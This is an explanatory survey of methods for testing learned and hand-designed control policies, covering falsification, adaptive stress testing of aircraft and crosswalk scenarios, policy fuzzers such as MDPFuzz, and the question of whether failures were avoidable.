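# Testing learned control policies: finding failures and measuring suboptimality

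## What a policy test does and the two questions it can ask

A control policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation a system can meet. A thermostat's rule is short enough to read, but a learned policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do at a wet junction with a lorry coming. Researchers have trained such policies to play games, move robot limbs and drive cars. Testers can't try every situation because, as Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, there are far too many. Instead, they pick some situations, run the policy from there and judge what happens. Judging is difficult because a crash may have been unavoidable, and a safe arrival may have taken nearly twice as long as necessary.

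### Policies, runs and values

Most of this work models the system and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions and a transition function *T*, where *T*(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Each step also has a numerical reward *R*(s, a) that the policy should make large, or a cost that it should make small. The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. For a delivery van, the state might include the position and speed of the van and of every vehicle nearby, plus the address on the parcel. The actions are steering, braking and accelerating.

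A policy π is a function from *S* to *A*. The network typically outputs a probability for each action, and testers often take the most probable one, which makes the policy deterministic. From a start state s₀ the policy picks a₀ = π(s₀), the environment draws s₁ according to *T*, the policy picks a₁ = π(s₁), and so on. The sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is a run. A disturbance is any choice on the environment's side, such as another driver's swerve or sensor noise.

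One way to score a run is to check it against a failure condition, a stated property that counts as failure ("the van touches another object"). The run fails if the condition holds anywhere along it. Another way is to add up the rewards or costs. The policy value is what π collects on average over runs from a state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s,\; a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

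Here γ is the discount factor (0 < γ ≤ 1), which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest total reward, or the lowest total cost, that any policy could achieve from *s*. The gap at *s* is |Vπ(s) − V\*(s)|, and some later papers call a state with a gap above zero a bug.

The tester chooses what goes into the sum, and this choice is the testing objective. It can be travel time, the reward from training, or a score of 0 for a run that fails and 1 for a run that doesn't. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, argue that it often makes sense to test for something other than the training objective. For example, a driving policy learns to balance several aims, so it can't be expected to minimize travel time perfectly, but it must not crash.

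### Test cases, oracles and fuzzing

The simplest test case is a state from which to start the policy. Betten and colleagues add a key that fixes every random draw in the simulator, so that a deterministic policy produces the same run each time. The procedure that decides whether a run shows a defect is called the test oracle, a term from ordinary software testing. Betten and colleagues define it as a function that returns 0 if the run passes and 1 if it fails.

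Test cases often come from fuzzing, which generates them automatically through random or guided changes to earlier ones. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) traces fuzzing to 1990 work by Miller, Fredriksen and So on the reliability of UNIX utilities. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop for policies. The fuzzer keeps a pool of candidates, takes one, alters it, for example by shifting a car or taking a few random actions, and runs the policy from the result. Cases that expose a defect go into the test suite, and promising ones go back into the pool for further changes.

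### A van with four start states

With these pieces in hand a tester can pursue two different questions:

- Is there environment behaviour under which this policy fails?
- Is there a state from which another policy would do better?

To find failures, the tester keeps the policy fixed and varies what the environment does. The tester checks whether a better policy exists by comparing different policies under the same environment rules.

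For example, a van might deliver parcels under a learned policy. Each minute on the road carries a penalty of 1, and a run that ends in a crash gets a flat penalty of 100. Each of the four start states also fixes what every other vehicle will do.

On the icy hill, the van is already sliding towards a parked lorry, and neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision. At the junction, the policy pulls out and hits a car crossing from the left, while a policy that waited would deliver the parcel at a cost of 12. On the ring road, the policy takes the long way round and arrives at a cost of 14, though a route through town costs 8. On the high street, it arrives at a cost of 9, and no policy can achieve a lower cost.

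| Start state | Cost under this policy (Vπ) | Lowest possible cost (V\*) | Gap | Does this policy fail? | Could another policy do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy hill | 100 | 100 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Junction | 100 | 12 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| Ring road | 14 | 8 | 6 | No | Yes |
| High street | 9 | 9 | 0 | No | No |

The two right-hand columns agree at the junction and on the high street. They differ on the icy hill, where there is a failure but no gap, and on the ring road, where there is a gap but no failure. The crash penalty of 100 is arbitrary. Raising it to 1,000 would widen the gap at the junction but would not change any yes or no in the columns. Changing the testing objective would change some of them. If the tester cares only about crashes, the ring road no longer has a gap, and the junction is the only state where another policy does better, which makes the crash there an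 avoidable failure.

Experiments have found both kinds of disagreement, and neither was rare. Eniser and colleagues tested a policy for LunarLander, a simple game in which a craft must land on its legs. They searched for a safe landing from each test state where the policy had crashed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Counting failures alone would have attributed all of these crashes to the policy. The test states came from a fuzzer that takes random actions, so the share applies to those states and not to ordinary flights. In contrast, Steinmetz and colleagues tested a policy on Gripper, a planning exercise in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The policy reached the goal from every test state, but a plan-improvement tool found a better solution for about 90% of them.

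A gap between a policy's performance and the optimum can be serious even when the policy does not fail. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that keeps choosing congested routes, which wastes time and also raises the risk of an accident or a flat battery.

A failure without a gap is still useful to know about, because the depot manager can close the icy hill in winter, whoever is driving. The zero in the table also covers only what happens from the hill onward. If the van could have turned onto a flat road two minutes earlier and the policy chose the hill, that earlier state has a large gap.

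### Why average reward settles neither question

The common way to evaluate a policy is to run it many times under ordinary conditions and average the result. According to *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), the state of practice was to run agents on environment configurations generated at random. Suppose that 1 trip in 10,000 starts on the icy hill, 1 in 10,000 at the junction, one in five on the ring road and all the others on the high street. The van's average cost is then

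0.01 + 0.01 + 2.80 + 7.20 = 10.02.

If the van learns to wait at the junction, its average drops to 10.01. This removes a whole class of avoidable crashes but changes the average by less than a hundredth of a minute's driving. The original average of 10.02 also doesn't show how far the policy is from the best possible one. The best possible average here is 8.81, but in a town with worse roads, 10.02 might be the best that any policy could manage.

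Counting crashes instead of averaging costs measures failures directly, but it takes a very long time with ordinary episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) calculated that if a policy fails with probability *p* per episode, the chance of seeing *N* episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which stays above 5% until *N* reaches roughly 3/p. One of their policies, trained to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, let it fall about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need some 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. That is more than the policy's entire training used. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at intervals during training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36 against each other. By the same arithmetic, showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million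 miles would take at least 100 million miles of test driving.

A policy can have a high average score and still fail in situations where failure was avoidable. Eniser and colleagues trained a two-legged walker that averaged 302 points, close to the maximum in a game that awards 300 for reaching the end plus some small bonuses. Their tests still found about 13 states per session from which the walker fell but another policy would have stayed upright. Random actions helped produce those states, so this count doesn't measure how often the walker would reach them in normal use. In their highway game, the policy averaged 21 points, and the best case was about 30. We can't tell from the average whether the missing 9 points are due to poor driving or heavy traffic.

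Researchers who care about both reward and property violations measure them separately. From each training run, *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) selected the policy with the highest reward and the policy with the fewest violations of a stated property. When policies tied on reward, the experimenters chose the one with fewer violations.

### The missing answer key

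To answer the failure question for a given run, a tester only has to check the run against the failure condition, though finding a failing run may be hard. The better-policy question is harder to answer because an exact answer requires both Vπ(s) and V\*(s). The tester can estimate Vπ(s) by running the policy, but can't determine V\*(s) that way, however many runs they do.

Software testers know this difficulty as the oracle problem: how to judge a program's output when no reliable source for the correct output exists. There are settings where it goes away. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) takes its oracle from a model checker, a program that computes the exact value of each state and of each action available there. But a model checker needs a complete model of the decision process, and one small enough to solve. The optimal value obeys the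 equation

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

so the value at one state depends on the values at the states that can follow it, then on those that can follow them, and so on outward. Thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe more than a billion different states. A street scene involves a good deal more than thirty facts.

Someone who could solve this equation for the van would have little reason to train a neural network. Steinmetz and colleagues make the general point that deciding whether a state has a gap is at least as hard as finding an optimal plan, and that learned policies are most useful where planning is infeasible. Eniser and colleagues write that the need to know optimal solutions "defeats the scalability of testing". He and colleagues dismiss asking human experts to grade each decision as too slow and too demanding for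 the range of scenarios a policy encounters.

The better-policy question remains practical because a "yes" is much easier to prove than a "no". To show that the policy does badly on the ring road, the tester needs only a route with a cost below 14, not the optimal route at cost 8. A route at cost 11 proves that the gap is at least 3, which understates the gap but is enough to show that one exists. To clear the policy on the high street, the tester has to show that no policy gets below 9, and on the icy hill, that every possible manoeuvre ends in a collision with the lorry. Practical oracles for this question therefore tend to confirm some gaps and miss others. When such an oracle reports nothing, the state may be fine or the oracle may have been too weak. To handle cases like the icy hill, Betten and colleagues keep a test case only if at least one policy from a chosen set has passed it,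 since a test that no policy can pass gives no information about the quality of any policy. This filter also discards cases that only policies outside the set could have passed.

This difference in effort probably partly explains why testers took up the failure question first. Mazouni and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on testing and verifying neural policies, most of them from between 2018 and early 2023, and singled out only two for examining whether a failure was avoidable. Testers now ask the better-policy question as well as the failure question. The framework that He and colleagues published in 2026 first searches for crashes, then looks for start states where a rival policy collects more reward.

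## Searching for environment behaviour that makes a controller fail (2015 onward)

Ordinary test runs of a good controller rarely contain a failure, so engineers use an optimizer to search for one. The optimizer chooses disturbances, runs the controller against them in a simulator, and uses the result to choose disturbances more likely to cause a failure. Researchers call the search for a run that breaks a stated requirement falsification. A single failing run shows that the controller violates the requirement, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the controller meets it. Formal verification can prove that no violation exists, but *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that exhaustive verification methods scale badly and that engineers who use them often simplify the model or check only part of the system.

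At first, testers mostly ran these searches on controllers that engineers had designed by hand or computed. Learned policies became common targets later, and testers reused many of the earlier methods.

### Turning a requirement into a score

If a test reports only pass or fail and the first thousand runs all pass, an optimizer has no way to identify which run came closest to failing. Falsification gets a finer signal from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Its basic operators include "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Signal temporal logic adds time windows and comparisons involving measured quantities, so the requirement that a car's speed *v* never exceeds 120 km/h becomes □(v ≤ 120).

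Each formula also has a numerical score, the robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating it. For the speed limit, the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,\bigl(120 - v(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose that a tester tries three throttle patterns and reads the speed every ten seconds:

| Throttle pattern | Speeds (km/h) | Margins (km/h) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
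| Gentle | 60, 90, 110, 104 | 60, 30, 10, 16 | 10 |
| Hard, then released | 60, 100, 118, 112 | 60, 20, 2, 8 | 2 |
| Hard throughout | 60, 100, 118, 123 | 60, 20, 2, −3 | −3 |

The first two runs pass, but the second has a lower score, so the optimizer tries more patterns like it. The third run has a negative score, so it violates the requirement. More complicated formulas are scored in a similar way. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

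Any general-purpose minimizer can now do the search. Lee and colleagues mention S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool from 2011, and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to an input, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck. Such methods choose the whole input signal, run the simulation to the end, check the score and start again. They don't use the fact that a run unfolds step by step.

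Dreossi, Dang and colleagues used that structure in 2015. As Lee and colleagues describe it, their method grows a tree of reachable states from the start state. The algorithm picks a random point in the state space, finds the tree's nearest state and extends the tree from there towards the point. Given unlimited samples, the tree can extend to any reachable part of the search space, including failures. But the method needs a definition of "nearest", which is awkward when a state mixes metres, engine speeds and gear numbers. It also has to set the simulator's state directly, which many simulators don't allow. Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues applied another form of tree search to falsification in 2019.

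### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

A searcher can also react during the run. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to pick the next input after seeing the system's latest output. At each step the network received the reward

$$r = e^{-\rho} - 1$$

where ρ is the margin at that moment. A sum of such exponentials depends mostly on the step with the smallest margin, so a network that maximizes the sum roughly minimizes the robustness of the whole run. In the speed example, a margin of 2 earns about −0.86 and a margin of −3 earns about +19. Margins of 60 and 10 both earn almost exactly −1, so in these units the reward hardly distinguishes between runs until they get close to the limit.

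Akazaki and colleagues tried this on a standard model of an automatic transmission. The network controlled the throttle and brake, and the model returned vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. They wrote nine requirements and gave each method 20 attempts to violate each one, with at most 200 simulated runs per attempt. On a simple speed limit like the one above, one of their two learning algorithms found a violation in all 20 attempts, in a median of 63 runs. Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, another standard optimizer, never found one.

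The result was different for the requirement that the car stay in first gear for a second after shifting into it. Cross-entropy found a violation in 17 of 20 attempts, while the algorithm that had done so well on speed found one in only 2. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that the learned search is less effective here because gears take only whole values, and that this algorithm tends to choose extreme inputs that don't break the rule. Across all nine requirements, learning needed significantly fewer runs on five, and the older optimizers needed significantly fewer on one. They reported each method's results at the time step that suited it best, so a user who doesn't know the right time step in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

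### Adaptive stress testing: the likeliest way to fail

The run with the lowest robustness is the worst violation, and it may be one that would never happen. Lee and colleagues observe that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment. Their method, adaptive stress testing, which they first published in 2015, therefore looks for the most likely failure. It needs a probability model *p* of the disturbances, which the tester takes from data or expert judgement. If xₜ is the disturbance at time *t*, sₜ the state, and *E* the set of states that count as failures, the objective is

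$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Suppose a pedestrian can end up in front of a car by two paths, each ten steps long. On the first, she makes one violent turn with probability 0.001 and nine ordinary moves with probability 0.5 each, so the path has a probability of about 2 in a million. On the second, she makes ten mildly unusual moves with probability 0.2 each, so the path has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The path with the violent turn is about 19 times as likely.

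To find such a path, Lee and colleagues treat the tester as a reinforcement learner whose actions are the disturbances. It receives these rewards:

- at every step before the end, log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is a larger penalty for a rarer disturbance;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed reward of zero or more;
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, minus the miss distance, for example how close two aircraft came.

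Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. The difference between the last two rewards has to be large; otherwise the learner does better by choosing ordinary disturbances and never causing a failure.

### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the software as a compiled program, so the search algorithm could not read or set its internal state. Instead, the algorithm gave the simulator random seeds, which fix its random draws, and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds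 that led there.

The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, replayed each encounter 2,000 times. It keeps a tree of the seed sequences it has tried and records the average total reward for each branch. On each pass it follows branches with high averages, adding a bonus for those it has seldom visited. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point, finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages on the path it took. Because there are so many possible seeds, a rule limits how many it can try at each point. After 100 visits to a point the limit is about 25, so the algorithm revisits earlier choices and estimates their rewards better.

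In the two-aircraft tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. The searcher could influence only the rest of the pilots' flying. It started from 100 encounters drawn from a model fitted to national radar data and chosen because they were likely to end badly. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several of these, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. One aircraft then began its instructed climb from below the other, and the instruction was reversed too late.

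For the remaining 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near miss was impossible or the search had failed to find one. The 18% depends on how the starting conditions were chosen and how much searching was done on each, so it is not an accident rate.

The likelihoods also need careful interpretation, because for continuous disturbances the product is a probability density, not a probability. The altitude-crossing example has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Another near miss, in which one aircraft turned hard while the other descended fast, has a density about 12 times as high, yet Lee and colleagues call that combination operationally very unlikely. The two encounters have different starts and lengths, so their densities can't be used to rank them. Density is useful for choosing between paths from the same start.

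### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The searcher controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Pedestrians are expected to keep walking in a straight line, and the reward at each step falls as the chosen disturbance departs from this expectation. A run with no collision receives a penalty of at least 10,000, far larger than any penalty for unusual walking in the results.

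Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network trained to choose the disturbances. Higher rewards (closer to zero) correspond to more likely collisions.

| Starting position | Simulator steps: tree search | Simulator steps: network | Reward: tree search | Reward: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
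| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The network found more probable collisions than tree search did in all three cases. Part of the difference arises because tree search never reduced the sensor errors quite to zero. Without those errors, tree search would have scored −71 in the first case, close to the network's score.

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps used by tree search is weaker than it looks. In the second case the figure is 43%. They also multiplied the average count for one tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search found a collision in the second case after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the network used. In the other two cases, the network used fewer steps even without that multiplication, by factors of about 6 and 16.

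The second case exposed a defect in the car. It reacted only to pedestrians already in the road, so it began to brake too late for someone walking steadily towards the kerb. The remedy is to make it look beyond the kerb. In the other two cases, the pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and concluded that these collisions don't help the designer improve the car. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) is part of the later work on such blame-aware rewards.

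None of the tested controllers described so far was a trained neural network. The transmission was a benchmark model, engineers had computed the ACAS X logic by dynamic programming, and the car followed a modified hand-written formula for keeping a safe distance. In the transmission and crosswalk experiments, only the searcher was a neural network.

### From stress tests to fuzzing learned agents

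These searches treat the controller as a black box, so they transfer easily from formulas to neural networks. Ghosh and colleagues applied falsification to learned controllers in 2018. According to a 2023 review by Mazouni and colleagues, the method fits a statistical model of how environment settings affect the safety margins, then repeatedly runs the policy in the setting with the worst predicted margin. Lu and colleagues used stress testing, training an agent to change the weather and the movements of pedestrians and vehicles around an autonomous driving system while it drove.

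MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022, has a simpler way of causing trouble. It changes only the start state and then lets the run unfold, whereas adaptive stress testing chooses a disturbance at every step. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out the algorithm in full:

1. Draw a set of random start states, which serve as the seeds of the fuzzer. These are situations, unlike the random-number seeds in the aircraft tests.
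2. Run the policy from each seed and record the total reward and the sequence of states. Run it again from a slightly altered copy. The difference between the two rewards is the seed's sensitivity.
3. Estimate how familiar the sequence of states is, given everything seen so far.
4. Pick a seed from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three seeds have sensitivities of 5, 3 and 2, their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%.
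5. Mutate the chosen seed, for instance by moving an obstacle, and run the policy from the result.
6. If the run fails, save the start state as a finding. Otherwise, put it in the pool if it earned less reward than its parent or if its sequence is unfamiliar. Go back to step 4 until the budget runs out.

Two signals therefore guide the search. Falling reward serves as a rough measure of approaching failure, much as robustness does in falsification, though a policy can lose reward for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Familiarity is there to stop the fuzzer from trying the same thing over and over. For a sequence of *M* states, MDPFuzz computes it as

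$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction measures how usual the next state is after the current one. The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for consecutive pairs, which describe the states seen so far as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. If *d* falls below a threshold, the fuzzer treats the sequence as new and updates both models with it.

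Pang and colleagues reported that their fuzzer found more failures with this novelty guidance than without it. The policies they tested included ones controlling a two-legged walker, a car in the CARLA driving simulator, and a team of cooperating agents, as well as ACAS Xu, a neural-network collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### The novelty guidance under replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the original code and found serious errors. In the cooperation task, the program filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their start states, so mutated seeds tended to begin where an episode had already ended. In the walker task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The code included a version without novelty guidance only for the walker. That version computed the familiarity scores without using them, which wasted much of its testing time. Mazouni and Gotlieb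 suspect that the baselines for the other tasks in the original comparison wasted time in the same way.

With the code repaired and a proper baseline built, the plain fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks, while MDPFuzz still found more in CARLA. These trials had a time limit, and the plain fuzzer runs far more tests per hour, so its speed alone could have explained the result.

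They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description, added three tasks and gave every method 5,000 tests regardless of time. The plain fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, where the earlier trial had favoured MDPFuzz. Outside CARLA, MDPFuzz took more than twice as long, because it spent more time computing familiarity scores than running the policy. They also tried twenty settings of the mixture models, and none justified the guidance.

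A possible reason is that most familiarity values in the study were close to either zero or infinity, as products of hundreds of density ratios tend to be, so the score sorted sequences very crudely. However, the experiments are evidence against this particular measure of novelty, not against novelty in general. Each comparison also used just five repetitions, or three for CARLA.

The rest of the fuzzer performed better, with both versions beating random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was LunarLander, where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of start states. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were clustered in certain regions. The fuzzer only matched random testing there, although a search that mutates promising cases should do well when failures are clustered.

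Later tools moved away from the mixture models. Wang and colleagues stop a run early when its states are too similar to earlier ones. CureFuzz, which He and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the familiarity measure with a curiosity score and balances novelty against failure-finding when it selects the next seed. Delta, a later method that compares a policy with rival policies, reuses CureFuzz data.

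### Looking for different failures

If a fuzzer reports 500 crashes, they may all come from the same weakness. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for varied failures, and they use quality diversity, a technique from evolutionary computing, to find them.

The tester first picks two measurements that describe how a run went. For LunarLander, these are where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling at that moment, and they form the axes of a 50 × 50 grid. The algorithm MAP-Elites mutates a stored start state, runs the policy from the new state and finds the grid cell that matches the resulting behaviour. It stores the new start state there if the cell is empty or if the new run earned a lower reward than the one already stored. Over time the grid fills with the worst run found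 for each kind of behaviour, and the tester picks out the ones that failed. A second algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores reward and searches only for behaviour unlike what it has stored.

Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests on three policies, ten times over. This is how the number of failing start states compared with random testing:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
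|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| LunarLander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi (a grid world) | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three. Novelty Search's results varied widely between repetitions. On the walker, it found anywhere from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer, depending on which measurements defined the grid.

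The evidence that quality-diversity methods find more varied failures is weaker than the evidence that they find more failures. MAP-Elites filled 189% more failing cells than random testing on LunarLander but showed no significant advantage on the other two tasks. The result also depends on how variety is measured. When Mazouni and colleagues compared the final states of the failed LunarLander runs, the quality-diversity methods produced up to 30% less spread than random testing. They attribute this to the craft touching down in many different places and then sliding into the same edge of the landscape. These runs count as many different failures in the grid, though an engineer might reasonably treat them as the same failure.

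### Gimitest

Each of these experiments needed custom code to put a simulator into a chosen state, run the policy and record the outcome. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this work for any environment with the usual "reset" function, which starts an episode, and "step" function, which carries out an action. The tool wraps both functions so that a tester can insert code before and after each call. For example, code after a reset can set the craft's initial speed, and code after a step can corrupt an observation or check a failure condition. A logger stores the runs. The tester supplies the search method and the test oracle, which defines what counts as a failure.

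Gross and colleagues used it to run three searches on one LunarLander policy, varying the initial push on the craft. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe after a push down and to the right. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer without novelty guidance each concentrated on particular clusters of failures. If an engineer had run only one search, their view of the policy's faults would have depended on which one they chose.

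The tool also works with several agents that act at once or take turns. It doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with third-party simulators such as CARLA, where a single test takes longest.

### What unavoidable failures are good for

All these searches stop at a failing run, even if the failure was unavoidable, as with Lee and colleagues' swerving car. Rewarding likely disturbances removes the most far-fetched cases, but a failure can be both likely and unavoidable. Assigning blame doesn't show whether a failure was avoidable either. The pedestrian who turned towards Koren and colleagues' car was at fault, but a slower or more watchful driver might have avoided hitting her.

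Some benchmarks are designed so that an optimal policy can avoid failure. In the walker task, according to Mazouni and colleagues' fault-diversity study, the obstacles are far enough apart for an optimal policy to pass them all. Most environments have no such guarantee, as Eniser and colleagues' LunarLander crashes showed, so an engineer reviewing crashes one by one may spend much of their time on cases that no retraining could fix. Lee and colleagues' differential stress testing partly addresses this by searching for failures that a baseline system avoids.

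Unavoidable failures should still be counted, because people who share the road with a system face its total risk. Suppose a delivery fleet makes 100,000 trips and has 20 crashes, 10 of which a better policy would have prevented. If retraining eliminated those 10, the fleet would still have 10 crashes over the same number of trips, but a safety case based only on avoidable failures would show none.

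In the largest set of simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, about 75 million, 44 in every 100,000 ended in a near mid-air collision with the older warning system and 36 with ACAS X. Both figures include any encounters that no warning system could have resolved. Lee and colleagues write that noisy surveillance, slow pilot responses and the need to keep alerts at an acceptable rate make it impossible to eliminate the risk, and that understanding the remaining risk was important for certification.

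A stress test can't give the total probability of failure by itself, because it returns only one path per start state. If the likeliest failing path has a probability of 1 in a million, but 10,000 other failing paths have a probability of 1 in 2 million each, the chance of failure is about 1 in 200. Estimating that chance requires sampling many encounters. The stress test helps by showing which combinations of events the sampling model has to represent accurately.

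Failures that a controller can't avoid in the moment also help people decide where and how the system may operate, since changing those limits can prevent them. The depot manager, for example, closes the icy hill in winter. An operator can lower the speed limit near crossings where a car at 25 miles per hour couldn't stop in time for a pedestrian. The altitude-crossing encounters depended on a five-second pilot delay, so the designers could consider having the system issue its first instruction earlier, though this would cause more alerts.

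For retraining, though, the engineer needs to know whether another controller would have avoided a crash, because the policy can't learn a better action from a start state where every action ends in the same crash.

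## Asking whether another controller would have avoided the failure (2018 to 2022)

The obvious way to check whether another controller would have avoided a failure is to put one in the same situation and see whether it crashes too. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tried this for aircraft and cars. They compared the controller under test with an older product, the same planner under other settings, or a model of a careful human driver. One group used traffic rules instead of a second controller. Most of the controllers tested were still not learned, and nobody had yet given a general definition of a better policy.

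### Two warning systems in one search

Lee and colleagues wanted to know where ACAS X, the aircraft warning system they had stress-tested, did worse than TCAS, the system it was due to replace. A tester could search for near misses under ACAS X and then replay each one with TCAS. Because the search itself doesn't use TCAS, it may find only encounters that neither system can resolve.

Their alternative, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two simulators side by side. They are identical except that one contains ACAS X and the other TCAS, and a single searcher picks the random seeds for both. When an encounter has ended in both simulators, the searcher has received a total end reward of

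$$r_{\text{end}} = g_1 - g_2, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if system } i \text{ fails} \\ -d_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where system 1 is the one under test, system 2 is the baseline, *R*_E is a fixed bonus and *d*ᵢ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. At earlier steps the searcher also receives the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators, so it favours likely encounters, as in ordinary adaptive stress testing. With a bonus of 10,000, chosen here for illustration, the end reward works out as follows:

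| Outcome | End reward |
|---|---|
| Only the tested system fails; the baseline aircraft pass 800 feet apart | 10,800 |
| Neither fails; the aircraft pass 600 feet apart (tested) and 800 feet apart (baseline) | 200 |
| Both fail | 0 |
| Only the baseline fails; the tested system's aircraft pass 600 feet apart | −10,600 |

An encounter that defeats both systems therefore earns nothing at the end, and the searcher has a reason to look elsewhere.

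Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for paths where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and these came from 10 starting situations. When they searched for paths where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39, from 22 starting situations.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS resolved the encounter by warning both pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to alert late, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can be a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its instructions just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed them, and the pilots' delayed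 responses made the aircraft cross twice more. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

In these comparisons, the shared seeds produce the same disturbances only while the two systems give the same instructions. Once the instructions differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can make the pilots fly differently. TCAS may sometimes have avoided the failure because its simulated pilots happened to turn another way. Even when both systems fail, a third might have succeeded.

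TCAS follows rules that had become too complex to adapt easily, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). Like ACAS X, it was not a trained neural network.

### Blame in place of a second controller

A tester without a second system for comparison can check whether the first one broke the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, by Corso, Du and colleagues, did this using Koren and colleagues' crosswalk test. The car was again controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula, rather than a learned policy.

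Their rules came from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a driving code that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed it. The code sets minimum safe distances ahead and to the side. For a car with no reaction delay approaching a stationary person, the distance ahead is the braking distance *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is the speed and *b* the deceleration. At 25 miles per hour, with the deceleration Corso and colleagues assumed (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), this is about 9 metres.

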